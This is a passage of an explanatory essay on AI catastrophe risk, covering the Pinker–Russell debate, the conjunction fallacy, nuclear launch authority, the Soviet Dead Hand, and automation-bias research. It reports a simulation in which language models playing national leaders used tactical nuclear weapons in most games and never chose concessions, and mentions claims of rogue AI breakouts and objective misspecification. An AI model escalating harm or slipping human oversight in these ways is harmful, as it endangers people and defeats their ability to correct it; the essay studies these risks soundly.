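| Organisations | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one handover in ten years |
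|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 10% |
| 20 | 1% | about 87% |
| 9, the number of nuclear-armed states | 0.1% | about 9% |
| 20 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | about 1% |

The organisations in the first two rows are equally careful. Someone who knew any one of the 20 well could truthfully say that it would probably never hand over control, but would be wrong to conclude that none of them would.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the organisations decide independently. Real organisations follow the same laws, hire from the same universities and read about each other's accidents. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance of any handover would drop to 10%, the same as for a single organisation. This is the best way to include Pinker's norms in the calculation, since a shared norm can hold back every organisation at once. But organisations can also share a bad reason for handing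 over control. If one company saves money by doing so, its competitors may feel they have to follow.

A handover also might not lead to catastrophe, because the machine may do the job well, or people may notice a fault and take back control. If only one handover in 50 led to disaster, the 87% would fall to a 4% chance of disaster over the ten years.

Pinker distrusts calculations like this. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so in his view a tiny probability for an unprecedented event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". That applies to the 1% in the table, but it also applies to a critic's claim that nobody would hand over control, which requires a lot of confidence. To keep the ten-year chance of a handover down to 1% with 20 independent organisations, the critic has to believe that each one's yearly chance is no more than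 about 1 in 20,000.

Pinker also objected that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, then any risk demands our attention, however silly, even a plague of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them, he would want to ask whether that was a good idea.

### Whether testing would catch the problem

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), the two men argued directly about handing control to an AI. Pinker said that giving an AI one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, without testing it first, was "so self-evidently moronic" that engineers needed no warning against it. He argued that real artefacts have several goals, as with a car, which has to get from A to B but also has brakes and a muffler.

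Russell argued that sensible engineers could fail too, not just moronic ones. However many goals engineers give a machine, those goals together amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the engineers will leave something out. Nobody who lists what people value thinks to include the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme if that helps it achieve the listed goals.

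Testing might not reveal the omission. Russell cited Intel's Pentium chip, which the company tested on billions of calculations without finding a fault in how it did division. Engineers could at least check the chip's answers against a known standard. To test an AI more capable than themselves, they would have to predict how it might use the whole world to reach its objective. Russell thought it would be extremely hard to gain much confidence from such tests.

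Russell already had an example of competent people choosing the wrong objective. In the Facebook exchange, LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook's system was not especially smart but had great power because so much of the world spent hours a day on it, and that the company had still given it "the wrong objective function". LeCun found this unremarkable, because early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and people corrected both mistakes.

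The Facebook case is better evidence than a thought experiment because it happened, and at LeCun's own company. Skilled people gave a powerful system a bad goal and discovered the harm only afterwards. That doesn't show they would do the same with a critical system, where they would presumably take more care, and the company was able to change course. LeCun's approach works as long as people survive each mistake and can undo it. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would make mistakes more harmful and leave less time to react. The fall in accident deaths that Pinker cites depended on the same condition, since engineers learned from many accidents, none of which destroyed their society.

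LeCun's longer-term answer is to build the safeguards into the machine, an approach he calls "objective-driven AI". *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a statement that such a system could only pursue the goals people give it and would have to obey its guardrails "by construction". If engineers can build this, they will have removed the danger of a machine that breaks its rules. But someone still has to write the rules, and Russell's point about the sky applies to guardrails as much as to goals.

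Pinker's best reply in the podcast was that the difficulties Russell raised also apply to the AI. If the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what an AI will do, it is also too complicated for the AI to foresee what people will do. The AI would have to learn by experiment, no faster than events in the physical world allow. A real AI would blunder, unlike the ones in the frightening scenarios, whose plans all work flawlessly. People would see the blunders and refuse to give it power.

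This is a strong reply to stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful overnight. It is weaker against the danger in the second premise, because a machine that already runs a critical system doesn't need to be flawless to do harm, and its mistakes might cause the harm. Pinker also gives a good reason not to empower such a machine, but he doesn't show that nobody will. He partly conceded this, with some irony, when he said that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community".

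Russell also conceded that he did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings, and expected people either to find a way to make AI safe or to restrict it severely. So in 2020 the two men's forecasts were close, but they disagreed about what the good outcome depended on. Pinker trusted an existing culture of safety. Russell said that such a culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, and he compared refusing to discuss failures to the conduct of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. If Russell is right, the forecast is reassuring only as long as people keep taking the warnings seriously.

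### From a silly film to a real probability

The probability of a real AI disaster depends on what machines can do and how the people around them behave, not on whether Skynet's operators are believable. Neither a ridiculous plot nor a gripping, well-acted film shows how likely such a disaster is.

*Fictional evidence* is a made-up story that someone treats as evidence of how likely something is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized this habit in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were historical cases. But an author chooses events because they make a good story, and shows the audience one outcome without the alternatives or their odds. Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to viewers who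 fear AI because of these films and to viewers who stopped worrying because they found the films laughable.

Amnon Eden, who ran a London think tank on disruptive computing, saw a lot of ridicule. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complains that critics "often attack the plot of films" instead of researchers' hypotheses. Some critics even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from those plots. Nearly all the serious writers Eden had read rejected the idea of a robot uprising and worried about machines that were indifferent to people rather than malicious. He cites only two press articles for the misattributed plots, so his "often" is an impression from years of following the debate.

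The complaint doesn't fit Pinker as well as it fits some other critics, because he took the AI that gives people tumours in order to cure cancer from Russell's own book. Russell protested that such stories were never forecasts. Philosophers invent them to show that a harmless-sounding goal can have terrible consequences, just as they invent cases to test theories of ethics. On that view, showing that nobody would build a paper-clip machine refutes a prediction that the story's inventors did not make. But people who tell these stories to audiences who don't know the convention have little reason to be surprised when listeners take them literally.

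Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, coined the term "Skynet fallacy" for predictions rooted in science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) applies it to a newspaper column that asks readers to imagine rogue AIs breaking out of their containers and designing a supervirus. He still considers the breakout plausible, and says it is already happening. Accepting or rejecting the column's whole story would overlook that some parts are more likely than others.

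Detailed stories mislead people through the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

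Professional forecasters made the same mistake in another of the experiments. Some estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher figure. The invasion made the break easier to picture by giving it a cause.

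The causes and details in a film can make its story seem more likely than it is. "A military computer becomes self-aware, its operators panic, and it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack" may feel more likely than "an AI causes a catastrophe", although it is only one way an AI could cause one. Steven Pinker is right to worry about this. He wrote in 2018 that people may judge two scenarios equally probable if they can imagine both equally well, and in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear AI of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Even when each assumption is plausible, the whole story can be unlikely. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 17%.

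But the same logic limits what a critic gains by showing that a film's plot is implausible. If *The Terminator* is improbable because it is so specific, ruling it out barely reduces the overall risk. A hundred mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance, would add up to a 10% chance. To dismiss the overall risk, a critic needs an objection that applies to every route, including those no screenwriter has thought of. Pinker's argument is at least meant to do this, unlike the jokes about Skynet.

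## Whether governments would let a machine launch nuclear weapons

Skynet and the computer in *WarGames* both end up able to fire nuclear missiles, and critics find this the least believable decision in the films. Their doubt is reasonable because, as far as outsiders can tell, no state has ever formally authorized a machine to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union came closest, but even its computers could not launch the missiles without a few officers in a bunker. This may change, because the written rules are weaker than people often suppose and new missiles strengthen the main argument for automation, which is that humans would have too little time to decide.

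### How an American launch works

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. When the order follows a warning of attack, the steps are roughly these:

1. Satellites pick up the heat of missile engines, and ground radars track the missiles some minutes later.
2. Officers at NORAD and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, judge whether the attack is real.
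3. Commanders brief the president on a conference call. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, nicknamed the "football", that holds the prepared strike options.
4. The president chooses an option or decides to wait. To prove who is speaking, the president reads out a code from a card.
5. Officers in the Pentagon's command centre, or in a backup centre, send the crews a short coded order.
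6. The crews check the order against codes in a locked safe. In an underground launch centre, two officers turn their keys together, and a second centre normally has to do the same before any missile leaves. On a submarine, the captain and other officers must agree that the order is genuine.

Land-based missiles can launch within minutes of the order, and nobody can recall them. A president who wanted to strike first would not need a warning of an incoming attack and could start the launch process at the conference call.

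Machines already detect launches, carry messages and guide missiles, but people still judge the warning, make the decision and turn the keys. The president decides whether to strike, while the crews only check that the order is real. The crews could still refuse to carry it out, as an officer does at the start of *WarGames*. "Connecting the computer to the missiles" might therefore mean replacing the crews, as in that film, or replacing the president, as Skynet does. The case against replacing the president is much stronger.

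### Singer's case against delegation

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America who writes about the technology of war, argued in a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, now or in the future.

His main reason is political. The decision would be the gravest of a leader's life, and people who rise to lead countries are usually confident in their own judgement. Singer doubts that an elected president would let an AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee. In a democracy, even proposing such a thing could end a career, since only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share the decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

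This argument works well for the president's step in the chain but not for the crews'. A leader who wants sole command has no particular reason to value a missile officer who might refuse an order. Singer himself writes that China's leaders want machines that follow human orders, and such a machine might suit them better than a crew with doubts.

Singer also doubts that anyone could build a machine fit for the job. Developers train AI systems on examples, and there are no data from fighting nuclear wars. Human commanders lack the experience too, but they can notice when a situation makes no sense. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field (2019, *Strangelove redux*) that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated attacks. This problem applies only to machines that learn, because a cruder device needs only sensors and a rule about when to fire.

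An enemy could also try to manipulate a launch system by doctoring the data it receives, perhaps to hide a real attack. A third country might fake an attack to set two rivals against each other. Engineers have found it very hard to make AI systems withstand deliberate deception, and Singer thinks no one could trust a machine with nuclear decisions until they succeed. A crude device is no safer from manipulation, since someone can fool its sensors too.

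Singer's last reason is that armed forces want AI for other work. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets and used AI to track moving objects and sort out what to hit. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so Singer sees no need for AI to find them. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which were for projects on nuclear decisions. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because it concerns what a nuclear power tried to buy rather than what its leaders promised, though a military might keep its most sensitive project out of published requests.

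Singer says that militaries turn to AI to save time, money or staff, and that they don't feel those pressures in nuclear war. But later in the same essay he warns that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10, which is surely a pressure to save time. He sensibly concludes that governments should limit these missiles, but a government that failed to get such limits might look for a faster way to decide.

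A reader who replied to the essay agreed that AI would not decide on first strikes any time soon, but was much less confident about retaliation. The argument from leaders' pride assumes that a leader is alive and able to give orders, which planners can't count on in the hour after the capital is destroyed.

### What the written rules require

Singer cites laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions", but the texts are weaker than that. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no treaty, arranged no inspections and did not define human control. A president who approved whatever a computer recommended would arguably satisfy the wording. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had made a broader political commitment,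 also non-binding, which covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

In section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared it national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). These safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than just not objecting.

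Section 1638 forbids nothing outright, sets no penalty and withholds no money. It also supports the "considered use" of AI to make early-warning networks more secure. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes final authorisation as remaining "firmly under human control". That is the section's aim, but its wording can't guarantee human control because it only sets out what "should" happen.

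In 2026 several senators tried to turn the policy into a ban. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines" (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the next defence act, ruling out AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

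The ban was not yet law in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The House committee's text covered military AI in less detail and deferred more to the Pentagon. Members of both parties had sought the same nuclear ban in 2023. It would be a mistake to read much into the delay, since a legislator who agreed with Singer would see no need to hurry.

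The difference between a policy and a ban has mattered more since January 2026. According to Liang, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that month to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a supplier can't set its own limits, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

When Biden and Xi met, Russia had made no pledge like theirs. Its nuclear doctrine, revised by Vladimir Putin that month, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. That seems to fit Singer's description of a jealous leader, but a president can also decide in advance what should happen after his death, and Soviet leaders made arrangements for this.

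### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, better known as the "Dead Hand". Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. If the Americans believed that too, they might be tempted to launch a surprise attack. Perimeter was supposed to make sure that Soviet missiles would be launched even if the leaders were dead.

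The machine checked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for communication from Moscow to establish whether the leadership had survived. In Field's account, three officers deep in a bunker were then to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch all the remaining missiles. Klare describes a system that informed launch officers, who had the authority to retaliate without further instruction.

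These accounts differ on whether the officer must launch when the conditions hold or may choose not to. If the officer must launch, the machine's report that the conditions hold in effect decides the matter. On either account, Perimeter was semi-automatic and a person had to act. But the computers determined who had the authority to act, so a false report that Moscow had fallen silent could have given three people underground the authority to launch the arsenal, with few ways to check the report.

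The system's current state is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, and Klare cites Russian media accounts that it now uses some form of AI. Nobody outside has been able to establish whether the AI exists or what it does.

The history of Perimeter gives the films' critics some support. The journalist David Hoffman reports in his history *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. They had a strong motive to automate, a secretive government and no voters to punish them, yet they kept the officers in the system. The United States dealt with the same fear by keeping at least one aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a general on board who could pass on launch orders if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

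Even so, Perimeter goes well beyond what many critics think any government would accept. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, concluded that the Soviet high command in its last years "was just that crazy", but that judgment may be too quick. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a rash launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether the bombs arrive instead of firing on a doubtful radar signal.

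Another reason, which Dr. Strangelove gives in the film, is that a threat is easier to believe when no human has to carry it out. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This gives even a sane and confident leader some motive to hand over the decision, or at least to let an enemy think it has been handed over. But a government could get much of the benefit by bluffing, without the risk that a failed sensor would trigger a launch.

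### A proposal for an American version

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published an article called "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". Both had worked on nuclear matters in government or the military. They argued that deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it can't destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or cut the president off from the nuclear forces. In their view, faster and stealthier missiles were eroding that belief.

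The figures explain the worry. A long-range ballistic missile gives its target as much as 30 minutes' warning, but Klare puts the flight time of some newer missiles at as little as five. Five minutes would barely cover the conference call. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggested that it "may be necessary" to build an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They listed other remedies as well:

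- strengthening the forces that could strike back after an attack;
- attacking first on warning that an enemy was preparing to strike;
- placing nuclear weapons near enemies' borders to push them into arms control talks.

Field judged that they clearly favoured the AI.

"Predetermined" decisions are formally still human ones, as a defender might say, since people would choose the responses beforehand. But in this plan the machine would in practice determine whether the attack is real, which is the only question still open on the day.

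The system Lowther and McGiffin wanted would also have gone further than Perimeter. The Soviet system could launch only after detecting an explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Theirs would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat", so it might fire before anything had landed, and a false alarm might be enough to start a war. The Cold War produced many false alarms, including the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983.

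Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference the next month that the department had no stronger proponent of AI than himself, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. He had read the article, and his answer to its claim was "No. We do not." He called a nuclear launch "the ultimate human decision", though he also mentioned "the immaturity of technology today". The second reason is weaker than it looked in 2019 because the technology has matured a great deal since, but the first does not depend on the technology.

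Horowitz doubted that the United States would build such a system, because its submarines can hide at sea through an attack and retaliate later. A president with only five minutes to decide therefore doesn't have to launch in that time. Lowther and McGiffin replied that the submarines would be retaliating after a first strike had already happened. That is correct, but their own system would also launch only after the enemy had fired, and it would not stop the incoming missiles. Either approach saves lives only if it deters the enemy from attacking.

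So the dispute is about whether a country can safely wait before launching. Most specialists think the United States can. A country with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy on the ground has more reason to launch early and to fear that a person would take too long. Horowitz's reassurance doesn't apply to that country, and Singer's applies only as long as pride is stronger than fear there.

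The proposal is weak evidence about what governments will do, because it was an article by two specialists and the general responsible for military AI rejected it within weeks. It shows that some competent people have considered the idea, but not that a government would adopt it.

### What the King's College simulation measured

In February 2026 newspapers reported that AI models had chosen nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, and Singer writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure comes from Payne, of King's College London, and means something narrower than either account suggests.

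Payne had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

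The 95% is the share of games, 20 out of 21, in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. It is not the share of decisions, nor of games that ended in the destruction of cities. The paper also gives 95% for a different quantity, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures, and this makes the two easy to confuse. The results for each model were more varied:

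| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column counts accidents as well as deliberate choices. Payne's game included random accidents that sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of such an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. The figures for tactical use may also include accidents.

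The scoring also favoured aggression. Each turn, the side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a side with enough territory won the game, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. But no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly, which is harder to explain as good play. The study had no human players, so it can't by itself support the New York Post's headline that the models were more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts". However, Payne mentions an earlier experiment in which LLMs were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

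The percentages are weak evidence because they come from only 21 games, played by models that newer ones have since replaced. But a larger study with the latest models would still leave the critics' question unanswered. Payne put the models in charge to see how they would play, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether anyone would choose to appoint them. Payne himself writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." Lowther and McGiffin had proposed giving such decisions to an AI, although not to a chatbot. Payne expects AI to take on work nearer to the decision, such as selecting targets and assessing how far a crisis has escalated.

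If anything, the results support the critics, because they give officials a good reason to keep the models away from nuclear weapons. Even a better result might be less reassuring than it looked. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time in games with no deadline, and a general who had watched only those games might have thought it too timid. But it used them every time it faced defeat in a game with a deadline.

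## When people keep the final say but follow the machine

A government can reserve the launch order for its president and still use AI for most of the work that precedes it. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, told Congress that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Keating reports that Cotton also called AI central to modernising nuclear command and control. It worries Keating that both statements can be true. In a podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), he asked what a human in the loop means if that human gets all their information from AI. Singer doubts that any government would let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but he told Keating that AI may make people more likely to launch them.

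The short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023), which Space Film & VFX produced for the Future of Life Institute, dramatizes this worry. By 2032 the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command and control to give commanders better intelligence and more time. A crisis then runs out of control, even though people take part in the decisions throughout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article about the film, also titled *Artificial Escalation*, argues that most depictions show a rogue AI or a malicious user and miss the route it considers most realistic, in which people "cede functional control to AI willingly" and believe they still have it.

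*WarGames* partly shows this, since its generals nearly retaliate against an attack that exists only on their screens. But neither film is evidence that real officers would trust a computer that far.

### How a person can lose functional control

A person can agree with a machine without deferring to it. A doctor who accepts 99 out of 100 diagnoses from a good program may have checked each of them and found it correct. The difference appears only when the program is wrong. A doctor who would catch the mistake still has functional control. Otherwise the program has it, even though the doctor signs off on the diagnosis.

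Lack of time is the most obvious reason a person might miss the mistake. According to Keating, an American president might have two or three minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Machines that react to each other can shorten the time further. Keating cites defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another knocked about 9% off the Dow Jones index within minutes, before human traders understood what was happening.

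A large number of recommendations can have the same effect without any emergency. An officer who reviews 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If a faster program proposes 960, the officer has 30 seconds for each. A person must still approve every target, but the check is much weaker.

More time helps only if the person has something to check the recommendation against. A reviewer who sees only the file the program assembled can notice contradictions in it, but can't tell if all of it is out of date. According to the Bulletin's article, even the designers of AI systems don't understand how the systems reach their answers, so nobody should expect an officer under stress to work it out.

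Fear of blame can also discourage people from overruling a machine. Someone who follows a false warning can say they followed procedure, but overruling a correct one is a personal mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Letting a machine's recommendation stand may feel like inaction, even when the recommendation is to fire. But people who expect to answer for what they approve could also be more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how much people over-rely on machines.

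### What experiments have found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, over other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong prompt, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. This is called an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, missing something the machine did not flag, as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because no alarm sounded. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both errors to people's limited attention, which tends to shift away from whatever a machine is monitoring for them.

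In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges. Some had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. It was very reliable, but it occasionally missed a problem or reported one that didn't exist. The gauges were always right. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without a computer responded to the same problems 97% of the time. When the computer gave a false prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The experiment shows that a good aid can make people worse at noticing what the aid misses, though a laboratory study of students can't show how often airline pilots would make these mistakes.

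Researchers have only recently run such experiments on military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of partly hidden aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

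People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, those with some background gave way in about half of the disagreements.

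These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, and some of those who changed their answers were right to do so. People also defer to other people, and they changed their answers most often when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training.

For their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the survey group in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group.

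The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and that both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the number of easy rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so the count seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust.

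Other cases give better evidence of excessive distrust. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the AI model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. GPT-4 is now an old model, and AI did improve diagnosis in a 2026 trial, but doctors working with the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

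Specialists also follow wrong advice, though apparently less often than students in a simulator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so on this measure the advice led to slightly more errors than it corrected.

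| Study | Participants | Wrong advice followed | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues (1999) | Students | About 65% | False prompts |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public | About 18% | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | About 8% | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Pathology experts | About 7% | All assessments with AI advice, right or wrong |

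The choice of participants may explain part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine used online workers who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. So it would be a mistake to apply the public's error rates directly to officers, though an officer with 30 seconds per decision also works quickly, whatever their expertise.

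Better machines may make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As an invented example, suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations and its user catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. An improved program makes only one mistake per 1,000, but its user trusts it more and catches only one mistake in ten, so an average of 0.9 get through. The organisation could have good reason to be pleased with the new program even though its human check had nearly disappeared. The lost check matters most when one mistake could be catastrophic, or when conditions change and the program starts making more mistakes.

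### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Keating and many others use the case of Stanislav Petrov to show why a person's judgement matters. In September 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five American missiles on their way. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told him that they could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported the alert as a false alarm. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested. It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

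Petrov had a few minutes, only one alarm to judge, a second source of information and good reason to doubt the computer. An officer today might have less to go on if software combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment. But such software might not have raised Petrov's alarm at all, since the radar showed nothing.

The case proves that a person can overrule a machine under terrible pressure, but not that most people would, since it became famous because Petrov did. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that a different officer might have read five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Keating also mentions Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who learned in the middle of the night that Soviet submarines had apparently launched missiles. He waited a few minutes and decided not to wake the president,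 and the warning turned out to be false.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in two separate accidents, killing three airmen. The crews did not overrule their machines in either case. In the British case, the battery's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

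Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, and note that Patriot units habitually relied on the automated settings. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed too, so the accidents can't show how much of the harm came from automation bias alone. They do show that professionals can let a machine's mistake kill their own side. These crews had formal authority to hold fire, but the army had taught them to trust the machine.

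### Lavender, Maven and the school in Minab

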